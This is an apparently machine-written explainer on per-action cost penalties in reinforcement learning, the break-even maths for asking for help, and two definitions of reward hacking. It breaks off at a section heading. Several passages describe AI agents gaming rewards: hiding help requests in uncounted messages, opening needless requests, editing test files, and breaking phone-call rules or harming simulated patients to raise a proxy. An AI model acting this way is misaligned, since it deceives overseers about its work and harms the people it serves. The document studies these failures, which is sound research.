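# Reward hacking under per-action cost penalties

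## What a per-action cost is and what counts as reward hacking

A per-action cost is a fixed amount that a designer subtracts from a learning agent's reward each time the agent takes a specified action. The action might be asking a person a question, messaging another machine, or calling a software tool such as a search engine. Without such a cost, the agent has no reason to stop asking for help it barely needs. The agent learns to take the action less often when a cost is added, but sometimes it also learns to score well while doing the job badly, which researchers call reward hacking.

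### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action if the rule involves chance. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. Because luck affects any single run, designers compare policies by their expected return. Training moves the agent towards policies with higher expected return, but it does not always reach the best one.

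Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the expected return in a way that makes the effect of a charge easy to see. Take each combination of state and action, multiply its reward by the expected number of times the policy visits it, and add up the results. If a designer now lowers the reward for one action by c wherever it occurs, the expected return falls by c times the expected number of uses. Hence

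recorded reward = G − cN

where G is the expected task return before any charge, N is the charged count, and c is the penalty coefficient, or price. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time with two help requests per task has a recorded reward of 0.80 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.70 when a success earns 1 and a request costs 0.05.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, use this formula with different letters. Their agent does simulated household tasks and can ask for help at any step, for instance from a stronger model. Each request subtracts r from the reward, and a success adds 1. The value of a policy is therefore S − rM, where S is the expected success and M is the expected number of requests, both discounted.

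N includes only what the reward function counts, so it can miss the harm. *CARE-PO* (2026), a method for training language-model agents to use tool calls sparingly, distinguishes useless calls, near-copies of earlier calls, and cues that the agent saw but never followed up. Useless calls are the most common and do the least damage, and a plain count captures them fully. Wrong answers occur most often with near-copies and missed cues, but a plain count treats a near-copy the same as a productive call and leaves out missed cues because they are not calls. The cost in *CARE-PO* therefore counts a repeated call twice and adds a penalty for evidence the agent never obtained.

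### Why designers charge for an action

The simplest reason for a per-action cost is that the action uses someone's time or money. A helper's attention is scarce, and Min and colleagues point out that interventions may draw on human effort or paid services. In this case, the correct cost is the value of the helper's time, converted into units of task reward. That value exists before training starts, so a designer who sets the wrong cost has measured it incorrectly.

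Other penalties are meant to discourage a habit, which the reward itself can create. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a method for training language models on multi-step tool use, rewards the model for covering the required steps of a task. Every extra call raises the chance of matching a required step, so this reward encourages unnecessary calls. The method therefore penalises calls beyond a budget. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six, so only the seventh and later calls are penalised. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) similarly penalises a robot's ineffective or unnecessary alerts and rewards timely ones. No actual expense determines how large such penalties should be, so the designer has to find the value that produces the wanted behaviour, usually by trying several.

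The third use is more troublesome because the penalty stands in for a prohibition. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) considers agents that make phone calls on a person's behalf and must not pester someone who does not answer, ring outside business hours, or skip a bank's authentication. Breaking these rules often makes success more likely, so a reward for success alone teaches the agent to break them. In simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained on outcomes alone broke comparable rules in nearly every episode. A penalty for each breach, combined with a reward for compliance and a few demonstrations, brought violations close to zero with little loss of success.

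A penalty can therefore replace a rule, at least in those tasks. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) accept penalties for soft preferences but object to using them for strict requirements. They argue that a fixed coefficient lets the model trade a requirement for other gains. For example, a language model that must never give unsafe answers may end up giving a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness. Anyone who later lowers the coefficient also relaxes the requirement, though the change looks like routine tuning.

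*A Fine Is a Price*, by Gneezy and Rustichini, reports that when day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, and the number stayed up after the fine ended. The parallel with trained agents is loose, because Gneezy and Rustichini explain the increase by what parents learned from the fine about their arrangement with the centre, and a reward-maximising program makes no such inference. The similarity is that a per-action cost, like a fine, permits an action that a rule would forbid.

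### Charges that look similar

A charge on every time step applies whatever the agent does, so it pushes the agent to finish sooner. If asking a person is the quickest route, the charge encourages asking, whereas a fee per question discourages it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses a model with both. An agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it or ask a human. An answer carries a fee, and each period of waiting for the human carries its own cost. Another search is worthwhile when its chance of success, multiplied by the fee plus the expected waiting cost that success would save, exceeds the cost of the search. If the fee is small, the agent asks at once and keeps searching while it waits. A very large fee makes it search longer before asking.

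Penalties on side effects depend on the state of the world. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract an amount that grows with the distance between the current state and a baseline, such as the state if the agent had done nothing. They want an agent to walk round a vase in its way, but still to break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. The measure they favour penalizes an action more if it closes off more future possibilities. A per-action cost penalizes each use of an action by the same amount, whatever its consequences.

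A penalty for detected cheating can have exactly the same arithmetic as a per-action cost. In software repair, Li and Shi's scheme subtracts a fixed amount when an agent edits the test files that are supposed to check its work. But the designer wants none of those edits, and an edit that the detector misses is not penalized. Help requests are different because the designer wants the agent to make some of them, and it is hard to get the agent to make the right ones.

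### Two definitions of reward hacking

Reward hacking commonly means exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, defines it this way and gives the example of a drone that earns its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. This definition is useful, but the word "loophole" doesn't settle hard cases, such as an agent that uses no trick but asks too few questions because the penalty for each question is too high.

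Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing two reward functions rather than by identifying a loophole. The proxy is used in training, and the true reward expresses what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if some policy π′ has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than another policy π. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2, while cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Switching from the first plan to the second therefore raises the proxy return but leaves the house dirtier. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no switch raises the proxy return while lowering the true return, even though the proxy still gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen.

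Skalse and colleagues prove that, once policies may mix actions with any probabilities, a proxy passes this demanding test only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equal. A proxy that penalizes an action by a different amount than the true reward does will generally fail. The test also covers only whether hacking could happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability gives no information about whether the trained policy does good or harm, and Skalse and colleagues also warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

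Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, an existing pattern of behaviour such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less of the true reward than the base policy.

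One of their test cases has something close to a per-action cost. A simulated controller gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward tracks the patients' health, while the proxy gives weight to reducing the cost of insulin. The base policy had a true reward of about −73,000. Training on the true reward raised it to −43,000, while unrestrained training on the proxy lowered it to −599,000, with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The proxy-trained policy is reward hacking under both definitions.

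Skalse's and Laidlaw's definitions disagree about smaller losses. For example, suppose a scripted assistant has a true value of 0.5. Training raises the value to 0.8, but further training with an excessive penalty for asking questions raises the recorded reward while lowering the true value to 0.7. Under Skalse's definition, the drop from 0.8 to 0.7 makes the recorded and true rewards a hackable pair. Under Laidlaw's, no hacking has occurred, because 0.7 is still better than the script's 0.5. If the baseline were instead a skilled human operator with a true value of 0.75, Laidlaw's definition would count the same trained agent as reward hacking.

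The definitions also disagree about very poor proxies. Training on the exact negative of the true reward lowers the true return, so it counts as reward hacking under Skalse's definition. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude it, reasoning that nobody would have chosen such a reward as a proxy. Their definition would also exclude a proxy with a per-action penalty so large that it destroys the proxy's correlation with the true reward under the base policy. This is awkward, because the designer may have set the penalty in good faith.

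For per-action costs, pairwise comparison of policies is the more useful starting point. A wrongly set cost often does moderate damage, and a definition that counted only policies worse than the base policy would miss much of it. Here, reward hacking therefore means raising the recorded reward in a way that lowers the true value, which includes harms and expenses that the recorded reward omits. Comparison with the base policy is still useful for judging whether training was worthwhile.

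A reward can differ numerically from the true reward without harm if both rank outputs the same way. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding a constant to the true reward doesn't change this ranking. A penalty for a compulsory log-in that every policy performs exactly once is such a constant, so it doesn't change what the agent should learn.

### A running example, and four reasons for not asking

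An agent faces easy, medium and hard jobs equally often and can tell them apart. Working alone, it completes them with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, respectively. With help, it always succeeds. A success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and each request for help costs c. A fixed policy specifies whether the agent asks for help or works alone on each kind of job, so there are eight policies. An agent that never asks has G = (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.57, and N = 0. An agent that always asks has G = 1 and N = 1, so its recorded reward is 1 − c. The true value subtracts each request's actual cost to the helper, which may differ from c.

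A preventable failure does not prove that anything went wrong. Suppose a request burdens the helper by the equivalent of 0.2 of a success, and the designer sets c = 0.2. On an easy job, help adds only 0.1 of a success. The agent should work alone and fail one easy job in ten, because both the recorded reward and the true value are higher that way. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a robot that must repair its own failures. When the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, acting alone has an expected cost of 7.0 and asking first has an expected cost of 5.4. At 80%, the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so the robot should act without asking.

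If the designer instead sets c = 0.9 for the same helper, the agent stops asking even on hard jobs, where it gives up 0.8 of a success to spare the helper 0.2. The agent has maximised the recorded reward correctly, but the designer set the penalty too high. In Pan and colleagues' classification, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats, this is "misweighting".

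An agent that stops making calls because training failed can look the same in the logs as one that stops because the penalty is wrong. Suppose the penalty is correctly set at 0.2, but training ends with an agent that never asks, even though asking on a hard job would raise its recorded reward by 0.6. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong tool penalties early in training may discourage exploration and cause this kind of avoidance. Because the avoidance lowers both the recorded reward and the true value, it is a failure of learning rather than reward hacking. To distinguish it from the effect of a wrong penalty, a designer can make the agent ask on hard jobs and compute the recorded reward with the penalty used in training. If the reward goes up, the penalty was not what kept the agent from asking.

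The remaining failure can occur even when c is set well. The agent might put its question in a routine status message that the reward function does not count, so the helper still spends the time but N stays at zero. Or, if the designer rewards the agent for every request it resolves, the agent might open needless requests just to resolve them. Raising c gives the agent more incentive to hide its questions.

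## When a costly action is worth taking

Whether to ask for help depends on what the answer adds and what the question costs. Take a single job in which the agent succeeds with probability p alone and probability q with help, and in which a success earns v. Working alone has an expected reward of pv. Asking has an expected reward of qv − c. The agent should therefore ask when

(q − p)v > c

The left side is the break-even penalty. In the running example, it is 0.1 for easy jobs, 0.4 for medium jobs and 0.8 for hard ones. At a penalty of 0.2, the agent should ask only on medium and hard jobs. Its recorded reward is then 0.97 − 0.2 × 2/3, or about 0.83. At a penalty of exactly 0.4, asking and working alone are equally good on a medium job.

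The rule depends on how much the agent gains from help, not on how hard the job is. Suppose the agent completes a job 5% of the time alone and 10% of the time with help. It will very likely fail either way, but the break-even penalty is only 0.05, so it shouldn't ask for help when the penalty is 0.2. The value of success matters too. If a success earned 10 instead of 1, the three break-even penalties would be 1, 4 and 8, and a penalty of 0.2 would hardly affect the agent's decisions.

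### Answers that may be wrong

Helpers make mistakes, which lowers q. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions that they could either answer themselves or pass to an expert with a stated accuracy. A correct answer earned one point whoever gave it, and consulting the expert cost a fixed fee plus a charge for waiting. A model should consult when the expert's accuracy minus the model's own chance of being right exceeds the total cost. If the expert is right 80% of the time and costs 0.1 points, the model should consult only when its own chance is below 70%.

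Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a similar result for an assistant that remembers its user's preferences. The assistant reads a statement that contradicts something in its memory. Perhaps the user has changed their mind, or perhaps an attacker planted the statement in a web page. Accepting a planted statement costs 1, and so does rejecting a genuine one. Let e be the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong. Instead of guessing, it can ask the user at a cost of κ (kappa) and receive an answer that is wrong with probability ε (epsilon), which is below one half. Asking and then following the answer costs κ + ε on average, so the assistant should ask when

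e > κ + ε

Moving ε to the left gives e − ε > κ, which is the one-step rule again. The reduction in the chance of error must exceed the penalty. With e = 0.3 and κ = 0.1, a question is worth asking if the user's answer is wrong 10% of the time, but not if it is wrong 25% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues caution that an assistant might do better by combining the answer with its earlier evidence. This would help if the user could give graded answers or the assistant could ask several questions, but it doesn't help with one yes-or-no question that has equal error rates in both directions. In that case, if the answer is more reliable than the guess, the assistant should follow it whether it is yes or no, and the error rate is ε. If the answer is less reliable, the assistant should ignore it, and so shouldn't have asked.

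The theorem's assumptions about the user are a bigger limitation. It assumes that ε is the same in every situation and that users are as likely to confirm a false claim as to deny a true one. Hossain and colleagues also admit some circularity, because they define a genuine change partly by what the user confirms, which makes the user's answer accurate almost by definition. Their working system doesn't apply the rule directly. It asks the user when its probabilities are spread widely enough over six possible memory actions, with the threshold set to allow at most one question in twelve interactions. But the system can be uncertain between two actions that would serve the user about equally well, in which case an answer is worth little.

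### Requests over many steps

On a longer task, a request also affects how many requests the agent will make later. The formula that Min and colleagues use, V = S − rM, takes this into account, because M includes later requests as well as the present one. In any state, compare asking now with working alone now, and assume that the agent follows the best strategy for the price afterwards. Write S_ask and M_ask for the first plan, counting the present request in M_ask, and S_alone and M_alone for the second. Asking is better when

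S_ask − rM_ask > S_alone − rM_alone

which rearranges to

S_ask − S_alone > r(M_ask − M_alone)

Asking for help is worthwhile when the increase in success exceeds the penalty per request times the number of extra requests. If asking now increases the total number of requests, the break-even penalty is the increase in success divided by the number of extra requests.

Suppose asking now raises expected success from 0.8 to 0.9, and raises expected requests from 1.0 to only 1.2 because the answer usually spares the agent a later request. The break-even penalty is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 per request. The one-step rule compares the gain of 0.1 with the full penalty for a request, so an agent following it would wrongly decline to ask at a penalty of 0.3. If asking now saved more than one later request on average, it would be worthwhile at any penalty, provided it didn't reduce success.

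Asking for help can also create a need for more help, for example when a helper takes over for one step and leaves the agent in a state where it can't continue alone. If asking now adds two requests in total, including this one, for the same gain of 0.1, the break-even penalty per request falls to 0.05. Later requests also depend on the penalty, so the agent can't calculate the gain and the number of added requests for each state separately. It has to work backwards from the end of the task, or start with a guess and recalculate until the numbers stop changing.

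Min and colleagues give a different threshold from the one above. Before subtracting, they multiply M_ask by the probability of success with help and M_alone by the probability of success without it. They repeat these weights in Appendix C and present the result as following from V = S − rM, but the subtraction doesn't produce these weights.

The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose that, on the last step of a task, help raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5 and asking adds exactly one request. The break-even penalty is 0.3, but the printed formula divides 0.3 by 0.5 and gives 0.6. At a penalty of 0.4, a policy that follows the formula would ask, even though asking is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and working alone is worth 0.2. Min and colleagues correctly explain in words that the extra success must exceed the penalty per request times the extra requests. But the algorithm they describe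 uses the printed formula, so their experiments don't establish how well the best possible policy would do.

### An experiment with ambiguous instructions

Min and colleagues tested their method on household tasks in which a person gives ambiguous hints and may move objects around. A small language model chose the actions, and a better-trained model of the same size could step in. The researchers first ran 1,000 training tasks with help triggered at random and recorded which states followed which. From these records they computed in which states to ask for help, given a penalty for each request, then trained another language model to imitate those decisions. The computation takes minutes and uses no further help, so they could try many penalties before training that model.

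| When the stronger model stepped in | Tasks completed | Interventions per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |
| At random, 10% setting | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| At random, 30% setting | 50.0% | 2.9 |
| Above a difficulty threshold, 10% setting | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| Above a difficulty threshold, 30% setting | 42.5% | 1.8 |
| When the trained helper asked, middle price | 62.5% | 1.0 |

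At the middle penalty, one intervention per task led to success on 62.5% of tasks, compared with 67.5% for 7.8 interventions. Each split had only 40 test tasks, so those rates are 25 and 27 tasks. The improvement over no help is 13 tasks, which is large enough to take seriously. The lead over random help used about as often is only six tasks, and each success rate has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Results were similar on a second split with simpler pick-and-place tasks, where the middle penalty matched constant help at 60.0% while using 1.6 interventions per task instead of 4.6.

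The difficulty threshold did worse than random help on the ambiguous tasks. It called for help whenever a model's estimate of the chance of success from the current state fell too low. This would be the same as the one-step rule if each task had a single decision and help always worked. Over many steps, it made control switch back and forth. The stronger model improved the situation slightly, the weaker model took over and got stuck, and the low estimate triggered another intervention. In a run that Min and colleagues describe, this switching kept the agent in states with a poor chance of success, while with randomly timed help the agent completed the task by step ten.

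The threshold rule measures how bad the current state is, but not whether one step of help will let the agent continue alone. On the pick-and-place tasks, the 30% threshold still completed more tasks than random help (57.5% against 50%), though it used more interventions per task (3.2 against 1.5).

### Answers that remain useful later

If the agent remembers an answer, the break-even penalty for asking should also count the answer's value on later tasks. Suppose an answer adds 0.1 to the chance of success on an easy job, and the agent expects five more easy jobs on which it will help equally. The break-even penalty then rises from 0.1 to 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. If the agent has only a 50% chance of being able to reuse the answer on each later job, the break-even penalty is 0.1 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.35. In both cases, a question with a penalty of 0.2, which was not worth asking for one job alone, becomes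 worth asking. For an agent that starts every task with a blank memory, the break-even penalty stays at 0.1.

Vandenhof (2020), in *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent that can query a teacher at a fixed cost in any state while learning. The agent has to choose between using what it already knows, trying something new and querying the teacher. Vandenhof's algorithm chooses by estimating the value of information, which is the expected improvement in later decisions from learning something now. In a maze and the Atari game *Freeway*, the algorithm beat the baselines, and access to the teacher brought more total reward than ordinary reinforcement learning.

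An agent can sometimes find the answer by trial and error instead of asking the teacher. If two minor mistakes would be enough, it shouldn't accept a larger penalty for asking than it would incur from those mistakes, however often it will use the answer. If a mistake would be more serious, asking the teacher is worth a correspondingly larger penalty.

### Paying to see the reward

Sometimes a costly action lets the agent observe its reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that receives a reward at every step but sees it only if it incurs a query cost. One of its examples is a clinical trial in which the reward is the patient's outcome, which occurs whether or not anyone runs the expensive medical test needed to observe it.

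Suppose one option earns 0.6 every round. Another earns either 0.2 every round or 0.8 every round, and the agent considers these equally likely. Seeing a reward costs 2. Trying the uncertain option once also loses an expected 0.1 compared with the safe option, so the total expected cost is 2.1. Half the time, the agent discovers that it can earn an extra 0.2 in every later round. With n rounds left after the trial, the information is therefore worth 0.1n on average, and the trial is worthwhile only if n exceeds 21.

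Krueger and colleagues argue that in problems like this, where the agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards don't change, the best plan is to take the costly action for a while and then stop for good. Skipping the action leaves the agent with the same information and fewer rounds in which to use it, so if the action wasn't worthwhile in this round, it won't be worthwhile in the next.

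The hard part is deciding when to stop making costly observations. With noisy rewards, a single observation rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that evaluates observations one at a time will usually value each at close to zero. It then stops too early, even if twenty observations together would have changed its choice and been worth their cost. Krueger and colleagues propose estimating how many observations in a row it would take for the second-best option to look as good as the best. The agent continues only if their total cost is small enough compared with the loss it expects from settling on the option that currently looks best.

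Information is also worthless if it can't change a decision. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so an agent gains nothing by observing the reward for being there. *Active Reinforcement Learning* includes a test environment with a corridor that forks near the end, where the agent should ideally observe rewards only at the two far ends. Algorithms that valued each observation separately did well there because they ignored the corridor. In a plain chain with one reward at the end, simpler methods did better, and never observing rewards did remarkably well when the observation cost was high. The experiments were small, and Krueger and colleagues warn against treating them as a rigorous evaluation.

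An agent that stops requesting feedback can't discover that it is wrong, whereas one that stops asking for help usually still sees its jobs fail, which gives it a reason to reconsider. If a few unlucky observations convince an agent without feedback that the better option is worse, no later evidence will correct the mistake. The argument for stopping permanently also assumes that rewards never change. If they do, an occasional check can be worth the penalty long after the agent has settled on a strategy.

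Later researchers treat such problems as monitored Markov decision processes, in which a separate "monitor" determines whether the agent sees its reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of an agent that can press a button to turn monitoring on, which lets it see its rewards but also incurs a penalty. The best final strategy is to walk to the rewarding square with monitoring off and collect a reward that the agent never sees, but the agent must first press the button to learn that strategy. Many standard exploration methods try actions that might turn out to be the best. Krueger and colleagues point out that these methods give no guidance on when to accept the penalty, because taking an action with a penalty to see its reward is always worse in itself than taking the same action without one.

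Some rewards remain hidden no matter what penalty the agent accepts. In an example from *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), one route leads to gold and another leads either to a snake or to a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never observe the outcome of the second route. It has to explore while remaining wary of actions whose results it may never see. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes another approach, in which the agent learns a model that estimates the missing rewards from those it has seen. This can reduce the penalties for observing rewards, but the agent can't detect errors in estimates it never checks.

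### Whether agents know when they need help

The break-even rules assume that the agent knows its own chance of success, and a misleading estimate can be worse than none. In the running example with a penalty of 0.2, the agent that asks on medium and hard jobs has a recorded reward of 0.83. An agent that asks equally often but picks the jobs at random gets 0.72. One that mistakes hard jobs for easy ones, and so asks on the easy and medium jobs, gets 0.60.

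*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) describes an early test in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin elsewhere. The agent had learned to run right, so it ran past the coin. The researchers let it call on an expert, a second agent trained on the new levels, whenever its choice of action looked uncertain. They tried five measures of uncertainty over 1,000 levels.

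Asking for help improved performance with all five measures used to decide when to ask, but asking at random times worked significantly better than any of them. With these measures, the agent asked mostly when it reached the far wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unexpected place. A method that looked for unusual observations did only about as well as random asking. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin, since during training it could succeed just by running right. If so, passing the coin would not make the agent any less confident.

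These agents faced no penalty for asking for help, and they had not learned when to ask. The experiment therefore tests predefined warning signs and doesn't show what an agent might learn if its reward included such a penalty. The researchers also trained a separate policy on the new levels to choose between the agent and the expert. It did far better than asking at random, so there were good moments to ask, and a policy could learn to recognise them. Such training needs access to the new conditions in advance, which designers seldom have. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a benchmark for the harder case in which the agent never works with the expert during training.

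Much more capable systems have similar trouble. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured several necessary details in each. The agents could recover the details by asking a simulated person. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 90.7% of tasks when it had all the details, but on only 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. The pass rate included no penalty for asking questions, so a penalty can't explain why the agents failed to ask the ones they needed to.

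A model can also notice a problem and fail to act on it. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, its written reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, but it submitted an answer anyway. Training helped when the researchers rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for useful questions and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks. Some of the improvement carried over between programming and databases, though there were only 30 test tasks in each.

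In the multiple-choice experiment, You and colleagues found the opposite error. They gave seven open-weight models 2,291 questions under 54 combinations of expert accuracy and cost. At the highest waiting cost, a correct answer from the expert scored at most −0.5, while a wrong answer from the model scored 0. Asking was therefore a mistake however unsure the model was, but the models still asked between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time. They asked more often when they were less confident, but barely took the expert's stated accuracy into account. With no penalty for asking, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4.3 to +5.6.

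These models were told the penalty in a prompt but had not been trained under it, and their step-by-step reasoning was switched off. After fine-tuning, three of the models lost 59% to 87% less to bad decisions on new questions with penalties in the range used in training. But their choices became less consistent across cases where consulting had the same expected score.

Taking the decision away from the model also raised scores. In a separate trivia task, You and colleagues kept the answers of eight models and an expert fixed and used the break-even rule to choose between them. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than letting the models choose. A simpler rule that used only each model's average accuracy did as well as one that used its confidence on each question, so nearly all of the gain came from comparing expected scores rather than from knowing the model's confidence on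 each question.

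## How the penalty coefficient changes the best strategy

Comparing c with a break-even value shows what an agent should do in one situation, but the designer applies the same c to every situation the agent meets, and so needs to know how c affects the whole policy. The formula G − cN makes this fairly easy to work out.

### One straight line for each policy

Each policy has a fixed G and N. Its recorded reward, plotted against c, is a straight line that starts at G when c = 0 and falls by N for each unit increase in c. The line is flat for a policy that never asks for help, because its N is 0.

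In the running example of easy, medium and hard jobs, the eight policies give eight lines, but only four of them are ever the highest.

| Price c | Best policy | Recorded reward | Requests per job |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Below 0.1 | Ask on every job | 1 − c | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | Ask on medium and hard jobs | 0.967 − 0.667c | 0.667 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Ask on hard jobs only | 0.833 − 0.333c | 0.333 |
| Above 0.8 | Never ask | 0.567 | 0 |

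The best achievable recorded reward at each value of c is the height of the highest line there. It is a convex function of c, which means that between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them. Suppose a policy is best at the value halfway between a and b. Its reward is linear in c, so its reward at the halfway value is the average of its rewards at a and b. The best rewards at a and b are at least as high as this policy's, so their average is at least as high as the best reward at the halfway value.

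The slope of this curve at any penalty coefficient is −N, where N is the value for the policy that is best at that coefficient. For example, at a coefficient of 0.2, an increase of 0.01 lowers the best recorded reward by about 0.0067. Economists call this the envelope theorem, and *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) applies it to a system with separate costs for communication and for the number of options it recommends.

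A higher price never increases the number of charged actions under the best policy. Let policy 1 be best at price c₁ and policy 2 be best at a higher price c₂. Then

G₁ − c₁N₁ ≥ G₂ − c₁N₂

G₂ − c₂N₂ ≥ G₁ − c₂N₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels G₁ and G₂ and leaves (c₂ − c₁)(N₁ − N₂) ≥ 0, so N₁ ≥ N₂ because c₂ > c₁. The first inequality also gives G₁ − G₂ ≥ c₁(N₁ − N₂). If c₁ isn't negative, neither is the right side, so raising the penalty coefficient never increases the best strategy's task return.

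The proof holds for any task, but it covers only the best policies, and training may stop at a worse one. A designer can check for this because each agent's recorded reward is a straight line in the penalty coefficient. Measuring G and N once for each trained agent is enough to compute its recorded reward at any coefficient. If the agent trained at 0.3 has a lower recorded reward at 0.3 than an agent trained at 0.1, then the first agent's training did not find the best policy for that coefficient, regardless of its request rate.

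### Long flats and sudden steps

In the running example, a designer could raise the penalty coefficient from 0.11 to 0.39 without changing the best policy. Raising it further to 0.41 would halve the number of requests that the best policy makes.

A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that one of these is always optimal when the objective is a weighted sum, as G − cN is. The graph of the best achievable G − cN against c is therefore made of finitely many straight pieces, and the best policy changes only at the corners. A designer who tries two coefficients on the same piece will see no change in behavior, and might wrongly conclude that the agent is ignoring the penalty.

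The best strategy changes in smaller steps as situations become more varied. Suppose the agent's chance of succeeding without help is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across jobs, and help always works. The agent asks for help when its chance of failure exceeds the penalty c, so it asks on a share 1 − c of jobs, and each small increase in the penalty makes it ask slightly less often.

An agent that is still learning may stop asking at a lower penalty than the best policy would. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that can use its own prediction without penalty, or take a penalty to get an expert's answer and then correct it. While the program is still learning to make these corrections, its early errors can make a useful expert seem not worth the penalty. If it then stops asking that expert, it gets no more direct examples from which to improve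 the corrections.

*Learning When Not to Act* reports that a moderate penalty on tool calls improved a language model's performance, that results changed little over a broad range of penalties, and that very large penalties lowered accuracy. The results could have changed little because the same strategy stayed best across that range. But the method also weakens the penalty when the model's accuracy is low, which would also make the results less sensitive to the coefficient.

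If the agent can finish the task without the charged action, a high enough penalty makes the best policy never take that action. Suppose the charged action is asking for help, each request carries a penalty c, and the best and worst possible task returns differ by 1. Take any policy that sometimes asks, averaging N requests per run, and change it so that it finishes the task alone instead of making its first request. The change affects only runs that contained a request, and it lowers the task return by at most 1 in each. The share of such runs is at most N, so the average loss in task return is at most N, while the change saves cN in penalties. If c is above 1, never asking is better. Montreuil and colleagues rule out some experts in the same way. If the squared error of the free prediction can't exceed some bound, an expert whose fee reaches that bound can't be worth consulting.

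### Policies that no price selects

Some reasonable-looking policies are not best at any price. Suppose an agent can choose between three policies:

| Policy | N | G | Recorded reward |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No requests | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One request | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 − c |
| Two requests | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 2c |

No value of c makes one request the best policy, because one request beats none only if c is below 0.1 and beats two only if c is above 0.3. Two requests are best until c reaches 0.2, where their recorded reward, 0.9 − 2c, falls to 0.5, the same as for no requests. One request has a recorded reward of 0.4 at that point. Above 0.2, the agent makes no requests. A designer searching for a value of c that produces one request per task will therefore see the agent switch from two requests to none, however small the steps in the search.

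One request is never the best choice here because the second request adds more (0.3) than the first (0.1). This is common when answers are useful only in combination, as when an agent needs both a customer's account number and their permission before it can act. If each request added less than the one before, every number of requests would be best over some range of penalties. With gains of 0.3 and then 0.1, for example, one request would be best for penalties between 0.1 and 0.3.

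On a graph of G against N, the policies that are best for some penalty coefficient lie where a string stretched over the top of the points would touch them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls this set the convex hull. The one-request policy lies below the string because tossing a coin between the other two policies would also average one request but give a higher return, 0.7.

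In an example from the 2014 survey, the neglected policy is the one the owner wants. A mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less in total. The owner prefers the mixed site because it serves clients with different interests. If the mixed site yields too little, no pair of mineral prices makes it the most valuable choice, so a reward that adds up minerals at fixed prices can't produce the plan the owner prefers.

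The one-request policy is a sensible compromise between requests and success, but some other policies reduce success without saving requests. In the running example, asking only on easy jobs uses as many requests as asking only on hard jobs but completes 60% of jobs instead of 83%. No penalty coefficient of zero or more would make that the best policy, so an agent that behaves this way has learned badly or can't tell easy jobs from hard ones.

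### Listening for a tiger

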